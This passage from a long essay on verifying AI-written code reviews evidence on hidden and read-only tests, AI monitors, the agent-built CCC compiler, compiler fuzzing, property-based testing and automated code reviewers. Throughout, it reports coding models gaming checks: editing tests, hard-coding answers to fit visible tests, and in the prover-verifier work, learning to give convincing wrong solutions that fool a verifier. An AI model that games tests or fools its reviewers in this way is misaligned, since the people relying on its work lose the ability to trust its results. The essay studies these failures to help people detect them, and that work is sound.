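Hiding the tests works against shortcuts that depend on seeing them. In ImpossibleBench, it brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because they could no longer learn from the failures. Lorica recommends a compromise in which the agent sees some tests but not others. However, held-out tests don't help if they make the same assumption as the visible ones. For example, the database that recalculated its values would also have passed held-out tests with values from the same formula.

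With read-only tests, the models in ImpossibleBench solved the unaltered tasks about as well as before, and they could no longer edit the tests, which had been Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating. Read-only tests don't prevent a model from writing code that is fitted to the known answers or that omits an untested requirement.

Adding visible tests had mixed results in SpecBench. When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, although that task had only 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but the requirement is unclear.

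Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but not reliably. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its cheating rate from as much as 92 percent to 1 percent. With the same instructions, o3's rate was still 33 percent. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 percent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, includes a case in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

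Letting the agent end a task by submitting a request for human help worked better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while performance on the unaltered tasks dropped only slightly. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Someone has to answer the requests, but that takes far less time than reading the program.

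Limiting retries has a smaller effect. On average across all models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

Having an agent review its own work for shortcuts is less promising. In the earlier study, Zhao and colleagues prompted models to do this whenever their score improved. This reduced the rate of apparent reward hacking from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on the graphics-chip programs, but the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems.

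Separate AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve more files. The monitors were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so current models may do better.

The remaining option is to change the training, which only the model's developer can do. A developer can reward the model using one checker and audit it with a stricter one that doesn't affect the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tests this on four small open models, which train on contest problems with a reward checker that has a loophole. If the pass rate rises on the reward checker but not on the stricter one, the model is probably learning the loophole.

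The developer could also use the strict checker as the reward, which would remove the known loophole. But the strict checker may have its own loopholes, and once the model trains against it, the developer needs another independent check to find them.

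## Case report: a 100,000-line compiler tested from outside

Independent checks are easy to find for a C compiler because several mature C compilers already exist, and any of them can show how a program should behave once compiled. A C compiler that AI agents wrote in early 2026 is therefore a good case for seeing how much outsiders can learn about a large program without reading its code.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write the compiler from scratch in Rust. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the job took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. The compiler, CCC (Claude's C Compiler), can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. It also passes 99 percent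 of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one from GCC, a widely used free compiler.

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a processor can run. It first checks that the source follows the rules of the language, then converts the program into an intermediate form, rearranges that form to make the program faster, and writes out instructions for a particular processor. An assembler encodes those instructions as numbers, and a linker joins the results from many files into one program.

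If a compiler crashes, the user notices at once. A *miscompilation* is worse because the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that does the wrong thing. A faulty compiler could make the invoice function wrongly return €14.80 from correct source code, and a reviewer who read every line of that source would find no error. A miscompilation can go unnoticed until the program fails in use, as *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) points out.

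### How tests steered the agents

Each agent worked in an endless loop of picking a task, leaving a note so that the others wouldn't start the same one, doing the work and merging it. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because he thought that without a nearly perfect check "Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

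The agents could easily split up a test suite because each one took a different failing test. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to split because it is a single huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files CCC had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With 1,000 suspect files, halving the group each time would isolate a single file after ten builds. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

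Here, GCC supplied parts known to work rather than stored answers, so any failure had to come from the other parts. A company replacing an old invoicing program could do something similar by running the new discount code with the old tax code.

### First reports from users

Carlini reported several limits. CCC could not produce small enough code for one early step in starting Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, and he used GCC's for the demonstration video. Programs compiled with CCC ran more slowly than those compiled with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. He tried hard to fix some of these problems, but new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

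*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blog post from three days after the announcement, reports that CCC compiled all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of the kernel without an error. But linking then failed with about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel, because CCC had written faulty entries for the linker. Carlini's demonstration may have worked because he used GCC's assembler and linker.

The same post reports a test of SQLite, a widely used database. The version built with CCC answered every query correctly but took just over two hours to finish a benchmark, compared with ten seconds for the version built with GCC without optimisation. One query accounted for about 98 percent of that time, while inserting 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long as in the GCC version. The CCC version would pass a test that compares answers and has no time limit.

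Even the first example in the project's instructions, a program that prints a greeting, failed on fresh installations of two popular versions of Linux because CCC didn't look in the right place for some standard files.

### Fuzzing a compiler

People had chosen all the programs in those trials. A fuzzer generates its own test programs. John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah developed two fuzzers for C compilers, Csmith and YARPGen.

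Most random C programs would be useless as tests because they would contain operations whose result C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. Two correct compilers may turn such a program into executables that behave differently. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard. Csmith, the program generator introduced in the paper, avoids these by analysing each piece of code before adding it and by inserting safety checks. Each generated program does a lot of arithmetic and then prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables.

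The tester compiles the program with two compilers, runs both versions and compares the checksums. This is *differential testing*, which doesn't require knowing the correct checksum. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three compilers, if one disagrees with the other two, it is probably the one at fault.

Differential testing can't reveal a mistake that all the compilers share. Knight and Leveson's programmers made many of the same mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs arise in work on the intermediate form, which varies a lot between compilers.

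CCC may be less independent, because Lattner (2026) concludes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust. (LLVM is the basis of Clang, another major C compiler, and Chris Lattner created both.) If CCC had inherited a mistake from GCC, comparing the two would not expose it. YARPGen offers some protection because it tracks every value as it writes a program and can predict what the program should print.

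CCC was likely to contain bugs. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) counts 351 source files and applies the same reasoning as Dijkstra's pᴺ. If each file had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 351 were correct would be 2.9 percent.

The first fuzzing results, which a user posted on the project's GitHub page, were poor. CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, although it passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard suites. The newest version of GCC that Yang and colleagues tested miscompiled about 0.005 percent of a million Csmith programs. The two sets of Csmith programs may have differed in size and settings, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

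Standard suites can miss these bugs because their tests are fixed and tend to use C in typical ways, while a fuzzer combines C features in ways people rarely would. Yang and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years with the fuzzer Csmith, and every compiler they tested silently miscompiled some valid program.

### Eleven repairs that nobody read

Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen on CCC repeatedly to find out how far it was from being correct. Each time he found a miscompilation, he asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a test for it. Regehr doesn't program in Rust, and the only guidance he gave Codex was a short failing program and access to GCC and LLVM for comparison.

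Yang and colleagues found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, which is far too much code to diagnose a fault from. A reduction tool shortens a failing program by deleting part of it and checking whether the compilers still disagree. If they don't, it restores that part and tries deleting another. Regehr's tool, C-Vise, typically got the program down to a few lines.

Reduction can go wrong by making the program's behaviour undefined. For example, the tool might delete the line that initialises a variable, so that the compilers disagree although neither is at fault. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* describes reductions that kept introducing undefined behaviour. Codex went badly wrong once when it tried to fix such a case, but Regehr noticed and discarded the work.

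One of his reduced programs comes down to a single division:

```
a = 3357492005      (an unsigned 32-bit integer)
b = a / 3           (worked out with 64-bit numbers)
print a number calculated from b
```

The value of b should be 1,119,164,001, because C drops the remainder. This appears to be a bug that Codex described as a wrong assumption about the size of numbers. A signed 32-bit integer, which can be negative, goes up to 2,147,483,647, while an unsigned one, which can't, goes up to about 4.29 billion. CCC had a fast division method for numbers in the signed range, and it wrongly used that method for unsigned numbers above that range.

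A standard shortcut for division shows why the range matters, though CCC's may differ in detail. Division is slow, so instead of dividing by 3, a compiler can have the processor multiply by 1,431,655,766 and then discard the last 32 binary digits, which divides by 2³². Together these steps multiply the number by very slightly more than a third. Up to 2,147,483,647, the excess is too small to change the whole-number result, so a test that divided 14 by 3 would pass. For 3,357,492,005, the excess is large enough to give 1,119,164,002, which is one too many.

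According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of integers. Regehr thinks most of them are mistakes someone might make when writing a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC.

After the 11 repairs, Regehr ran each fuzzer overnight.

| Version of CCC | Csmith programs miscompiled | YARPGen programs miscompiled |
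|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 101 | 5 of 101 |
| After 11 repairs | 0 of about 200,000 | 0 of about 200,000 |

Regehr didn't read the repairs either. He writes that he doesn't know whether they are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and that he doesn't care to try to understand the compiler. But if Codex had only made CCC recognise the short failing programs, YARPGen's new programs would have kept failing. The Csmith result is even better evidence, because Codex made all 11 repairs in response to YARPGen failures, so Csmith's programs served as held-out tests.

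### What 200,000 clean tests cover

By the rule of three, 200,000 passes without a failure imply, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. This limit applies only to programs generated by the fuzzers, and to each fuzzer separately.

Many real programs use features that the fuzzers leave out. In 2011, Csmith generated no text strings, no numbers with decimal points and no functions that call themselves. The first version of YARPGen, which Regehr used, generates no loops. The clean runs also don't cover two known gaps in CCC, both listed in the README, the introductory file in Anthropic's *CCC* code repository. CCC has some failures with complex numbers, and it ignores the C keyword for data that several parts of a program can safely change at once. Ignoring that keyword could cause occasional failures that are hard to reproduce.

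More nights of the same fuzzing would tighten the limit but wouldn't widen what it covers. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) explains that every fuzzer eventually stops finding many new bugs in a compiler, because its programs can't reach certain parts of the compiler's code. After Csmith had apparently reached that point with GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many bugs in both. YARPGen found 83 new ones in GCC and 62 in LLVM. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr) describes a later version that targets loops and found another 122 bugs across several compilers. Switching to a different fuzzer after a few clean nights is therefore probably more useful than running the same one for a month.

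The result also applies only to the version Regehr tested. Since new features in CCC often broke old ones, every later change would require testing again. RISE, an industry project that supports software for RISC-V processors, runs Csmith and YARPGen against GCC continuously.

Neither fuzzer checks whether CCC rejects invalid programs. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that CCC handled correct code well in small trials but was very poor at detecting errors. He attributes this to training data, since most published C code contains no such errors. The choice of tests may matter as much, and seems to have mattered for the Claude-written compiler that Zhao and colleagues tested.

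Jones also found that at least one optimisation did nothing, although CCC contained code meant to perform it. The compiled program still gave the right answer, so comparing checksums would not reveal the fault.

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is an April Fools' article with real measurements. Switching from GCC to CCC cut performance by more than 70 percent on average across eight standard benchmark programs. One of the eight consistently crashed on an Arm processor but completed some runs on x86 processors.

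### Did the agents build a compiler or fit the tests?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that CCC hard-codes values to satisfy its tests and will not generalise. More broadly, he argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit itself to any fixed way of testing, whereas a proof covers every input.

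Lattner examined the code and its history and came to a more mixed view. He called CCC a competent textbook implementation, like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, but he saw signs that the agents had worked towards the tests. He was most concerned about system headers, the standard files that declare what the operating system provides to programs. CCC seemed not to read them and instead had the parts its tests needed hard-coded. He concluded that CCC would not generalise well beyond its test suite and thought the list of reported bugs confirmed this.

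Regehr's experiment is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the strongest form of the claim. Eleven repairs were enough to make CCC work on the programs that his fuzzers generate. He had thought it quite possible that the agents had fitted CCC so closely to its tests that no reasonable number of repairs would make it work on other programs. CCC is clearly very different from Codex's lookup-table "compiler" in SpecBench.

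However, the experiment doesn't test Lattner's point about headers, because the generated programs mostly do arithmetic and need very little from the operating system. The greeting program that failed on fresh installations did need standard headers, and CCC couldn't find two of them. The agents seem to have built a general translator for the core of C, with some careless mistakes about integers, and fitted some of the surrounding parts to the systems and programs they were testing on.

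The README now lists more than 150 further projects as built by CCC. If accurate, the list would be good evidence of generality, but Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph. In that paragraph, a person advises against using the compiler, says that nobody has validated it, and warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

### When there is no GCC to compare with

A company that asks an agent for a new invoicing system may have no older system to compare it with, and a second system written by the same model may contain the same mistakes. In *property-based testing*, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. This requires neither a second program nor stored answers.

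The choice of rule matters a great deal. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, gives the example of a function that sorts a list. Its rule is that no item in the result may be larger than the next, but a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Requiring the result to contain the same values as the original list rules that out, but a function that drops duplicates still passes. The tester also has to require that each value occurs as many times as in the original.

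For the invoice function, a good rule to test is that increasing the discount by €1 lowers the total by €1.20. The faulty function, which wrongly takes the discount off after tax, lowers the total by only €1, so it fails on the first order. The tester might instead require that rearranging the items never changes the total, but the faulty function would pass that test. The tool will probably also generate an order whose discount is larger than its price, and somebody will then have to decide what the total should be.

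Thinking of good rules takes time and knowledge of the subject, which is one reason ordinary tests are more popular. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to do this work. The agent read a piece of Python code and its documentation, proposed rules that the code seemed intended to follow, and wrote tests for them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the code or the test was at fault, and reported a bug only if it thought the bug was real. It also checked whether passing tests were meaningful. In one run, it noticed that a test it had written ignored any failure. Once corrected, the test failed and revealed a bug.

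The researchers ran the agent on 100 popular packages, 30 chosen by hand and 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or about $5.56 each.

Many of the reports were wrong. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50 from the 80 percent that an AI grader had scored highest. They considered 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the share of valid bugs in that group could be anywhere from 42 to 70 percent. The share may be lower among all 984 reports, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The two researchers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, so even a person may find it hard to tell whether something is a bug.

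Ranking the reports helped a lot. Of the 21 that got full marks from the AI grader under a revised scoring system, 18 were valid. Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of about $10 per valid bug, excluding the time people spent checking. In a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three experts reviewed the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug.

The agent found bugs in major packages, including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. One was in a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent could test for this without knowing which random number was correct, and it found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers. The bug came from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which can leave mostly rounding error. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, but the researchers wrote a better one, and NumPy's maintainers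 accepted it.

A test can also check a rule that seems sensible but is false. The agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years when it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give dates in the older Julian calendar. The agent had no way to tell an unusual but deliberate choice from a mistake.

This limitation matters more for a program that nobody has read. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only claims made in the code and its documentation, which makes sense for established packages whose maintainers can settle doubts. If an agent wrote both the code and the documentation, and misread the specification, the documentation may well describe the wrong behavior. The rules should then come from the specification, and someone who knows the subject should check them.

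## Experiments and deployment data on automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can read all 100,000 lines of a program that no person will read, and it doesn't need an older program to compare with. The usefulness of its reports depends on how many are right. When it reports no faults, we need to know how many it tends to miss to judge how far to trust the code, and that is much harder to measure.

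### Why checking can be easier than writing

An agent writing an invoice function has to get the discount, tax and rounding right for every possible order, but a reviewer can show that the function is wrong with a single order, such as the notebooks and the pen, for which it returns €14.80 when the specification gives €14.40. Trębacz similarly argues that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few targeted guesses about what could be wrong and a check of each. Anyone can then confirm the counterexample by running the program on that order, without reading the code.

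This advantage applies to rejecting programs. As with testing, finding no fault doesn't show that there is none, and ruling out every counterexample can be as hard as writing the program correctly.

A faulty program is harder to reject when the fault is something missing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python projects. The official tests showed that 101 were defective. In 76 of those, GPT-5.4 had left out required behaviour, and in another 16 it had changed no code.

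In one task, Django had to reject anything other than true or false for a certain database option. The agent added a check in the right place and a test to go with it. But Python treats 1 as equal to true, so the check still let 1 through. A reviewer who didn't think to try 1 would see nothing wrong with the patch. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, saw only the patches, it accepted all nine patches in one group that had omissions.

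Guo and colleagues deliberately used weak reviewers to see what would help them. Two of the six reviewers judged all 122 patches in the main trial correctly when given the results of the official tests. This is a best case, because those tests already determine whether a patch is correct. With automatically generated tests, the system caught 76 percent of GPT-5.4's defective patches but rejected 66 percent of the acceptable ones. At those rates, if 70 of 100 patches were acceptable, it would reject about 46 good patches and 23 bad ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be mistaken.

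Faults that span several files, such as a discount subtracted twice, are also hard to expose because the reviewer has to work out how the files interact before it can construct an order that triggers the fault.

### Two early experiments

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases.

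CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. The programs were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines or files.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's work easier to check in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. When they trained a model only to get the answers right, its accuracy rose, but people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

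The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely correct, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it rated as likely correct. Each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the sneaky prover's latest ones. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss known as the *legibility tax*.

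Researchers have applied this to code only to a limited extent. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) tested related training methods on a code validation task, and all of them made the verifier modestly more accurate than one trained alone. That doesn't show that people could follow the code more easily. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a separate model to translate finished solutions into a form that is easier to check, so that the solver doesn't have to give up accuracy, but the experiments still use school mathematics. Neither paper shows that an agent can write a large program that a weaker checker can follow.

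### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

In OpenAI's December 2025 report on its automated reviewer, Trębacz writes that CriticGPT shaped the methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. One difference is that the new reviewer can see more than most earlier systems, which gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. That is fast, but if a change makes an invoice function return cents instead of euros, the new lines may look fine until the reviewer opens the file that prints the invoice.

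When OpenAI gave GPT-5 only the code change, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, though Trębacz acknowledges that they found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain.

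OpenAI chose to favour precision (the share of reports that are real faults) over recall (the share of real faults reported), because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Its formula for the value of a comment is:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the comment
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a comment is 80 percent likely to be correct, fixing the fault now would save 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment then saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 35 minutes. If it is only 10 percent likely to be correct, the result is 0.1 × 60 − 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −17.5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. With these numbers, a comment is worth making if it is more than one third likely to be correct.

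That threshold depends heavily on how much time the fault would take up. If it would take up ten hours, checking even the comment with a 10 percent chance saves 36.5 minutes on average. The threshold also depends on how long checking takes. Trębacz sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right. If checking takes an hour, the comment with an 80 percent chance loses 15 minutes on average.

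An automated reviewer tuned to save developers' time leaves out low-confidence findings, so it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a program they haven't read is safe. That person could ask for every finding and have another agent try to confirm each one by running the program. OpenAI makes a different tradeoff for the automatic checks it uses in training, accepting more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

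By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent in the cloud, and 46 percent of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on agents' code. But an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and these figures don't measure faults in the other 64 percent of the agent's pull requests.

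OpenAI also tested how much computation a review needs. The researchers collected faults that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then tested whether a new reviewer could find them with limited computation. Even with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code, it found a large share of the serious faults. But recall was lower on model-written code and fell faster there as computation was reduced. Saving money by limiting review computation may therefore reduce detection most in the code that people are least likely to read.

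### What a test set of known faults leaves out

The budget experiment can't show how many faults the reviewer misses overall. Suppose a program has 100 faults and earlier reviewers have found only 60 of them. A test set of known faults can include only those 60. A new reviewer that finds 54 of them scores 90 percent, whether it finds all of the other 40 faults or none. In OpenAI's experiment, an earlier model had found the faults in the test set, and the new reviewer may well miss some of the same kinds of faults that the earlier model missed.

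Faults discovered after release make a better test of an automated reviewer, because the original reviewers missed them. The test set still omits any fault that nobody has found yet. Planting faults avoids this problem, since whoever planted them has a full list, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests AI reviewers on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The original reviewers caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the other half surfaced afterwards. The AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time of the pull request and isn't told that there is a bug.

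Claude Opus 5 listed the known bug among its top five findings in 79.6 percent of cases where people had caught it before merging and 64.2 percent of cases where it surfaced later. The average, 71.9 percent, was up from 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The benchmark doesn't measure precision, because a reviewer's other findings could be real faults that nobody had recorded.

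### Larger changes and larger code bases

Reviewers on CRBugBench were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of changed lines (on a logarithmic scale) cut the odds of catching it by about 41 percent, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Half of the changes had fewer than about 190 lines, so most were far smaller than a whole program. Bugs were also harder to catch in changes that mixed kinds of files, such as source code and tests.

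After adjusting for the size of the change, the researchers found that the size of the surrounding project made no clear difference. But results dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from two of a large company's repositories, which averaged more than 100,000 source files each. Only 23 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. That difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason is that models had seen some of the open-source code in training, whereas the company's code was private.

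As reviewers, the six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8 percent of their steps. Some bugs were found only by running code. For example, in one project Claude Opus 5 built the software and found that the build output was missing a required file.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents examine each pull request and check one another's findings. The agents reported an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50, which works out to fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines on the large changes and more than 10 on the small ones. As in the Cisco study of human reviewers, large changes may contain fewer faults per line, or reviewers may miss more of them.

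An average review by this system costs $15 to $25. If someone split a 100,000-line program into 100 pieces, reviewing them all at $25 each would cost $2,500, though pieces of that size would probably cost more than average. This is still cheap compared with 250 hours of a person's time, but splitting the program can hide faults that involve more than one piece.

Experiments with planted bugs don't settle how much the size of a change affects automated review. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* by Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), five models reviewed 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. The leading model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines to 0.043 on changes of more than 150. But every planted bug was in a change of at most 40 lines, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the difference between planted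 and real bugs. The models also received only the changes, and the researchers extracted the locations of the real bugs automatically.

Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, planted 11 faults in a program of about 500 lines and had a small model review it one function at a time. The model found six, but none of the three that broke a program-wide rule. It found ten when given a tool for looking up documentation and a second version of the program, which followed strict coding conventions and had the rules written next to the code they governed. The trial was tiny, and an earlier review prompt had given the opposite result, but the trial suggests that making the agent write code in a form that suits the reviewer could be useful.

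None of these experiments planted faults in a 100,000-line program, so the share of faults a reviewer would catch in one is unknown. The other evidence suggests the share would be lower than in a small change, especially for faults that involve several files.

### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may misread the specification the same way twice. Using a model from another company as the reviewer may not fully solve this, because programs by different authors also tend to fail on the same inputs.

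In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 short items and plant five errors in each. Only ten of the items were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. The reviewers were Claude in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7 percent.

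The two models still missed 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors together, so they tended to miss the same errors.

GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different one. On the 29 items with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On the code alone, though, Claude's reviews scored higher than any other model's. The 56.7 percent is also the best result among the mixed pairs Song examined; the worst was 44.7 percent. A program decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and it could credit a comment that named the right line without identifying the error.

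On CRBugBench, combining reviews from different models worked no better than combining reviews from the same model. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol included the bug in its top five findings in about 57 percent of cases. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61 percent, and combining reviews from three different models raised it to 60 percent. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list raised the figure to 63 percent at no extra cost.

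A different model is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't provide independent evidence. A human reviewer may add more variety than a second model. On CRBugBench, people were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs. Together, the original human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 caught 82.1 percent of the known bugs. The benchmark's design partly determines the human share of that figure, because half of the bugs were by definition ones that people had caught.

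### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz responds to the worry about over-reliance by saying that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes, but she gives no figures, and other changes may explain any drop. Anthropic's system leaves approval to a person. After Anthropic introduced it, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked less than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore bad comments without marking them, so the true share of incorrect findings could be higher.

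As with tests, a clean review means even less if the agent has kept revising the program until it got one. The first review is more informative. Suppose the reviewer found 40 real faults in that review and catches 64 percent of faults, as Claude Opus 5 did with the bugs that surfaced after merging. The program originally had about 62 faults, and about 22 remain after the agent fixes the 40. This estimate is rough, and probably too low for a large program if reviewers catch a smaller share of faults in large programs.

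### Writing to please the reviewer

A coding model could also learn to write faulty code that the reviewer accepts. In mathematics, Kirchner and colleagues showed that a prover rewarded only for convincing a fixed verifier could learn to give convincing solutions that were wrong more than 80 percent of the time. Larger verifiers and those from later training rounds were harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not improve with further rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can predict the verifier's mistakes, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. Such similarity is a concern for OpenAI, whose coding agent and reviewer are the same model.

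OpenAI treats its training checks and its deployed reviewer as separate systems with different aims, which may reduce the pressure to produce code that merely passes the reviewer. It also monitors whether the reviewer finds fewer useful problems in Codex's code than in people's code. Trębacz acknowledges that there is no straightforward way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. If the model became good at this, the reviewer would comment less often, which would also happen if the code had improved.

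An explanation can mislead a reviewer even if nobody intended it to. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a condition that didn't match the intended behavior given in both a code comment and the pull request description. In another task, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file.

Someone accepting an unread program can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the specification but not the agent's account of its work. She can also ask the reviewer for an input that makes the program fail, wherever possible. Then she can run the program on that input and compare the result with the specification, without having to decide whether the agent or the reviewer has the better explanation.

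## Machine-checked proofs in place of reading

Unlike a review that finds no faults, a machine-checked proof can rule out every failing input, as long as someone has defined failure precisely. A person states a property that the program must have, and a model writes the program and a proof that it has that property. A small program called the checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The person has to read the property, but not the program or the proof.

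### A proof about the invoice function

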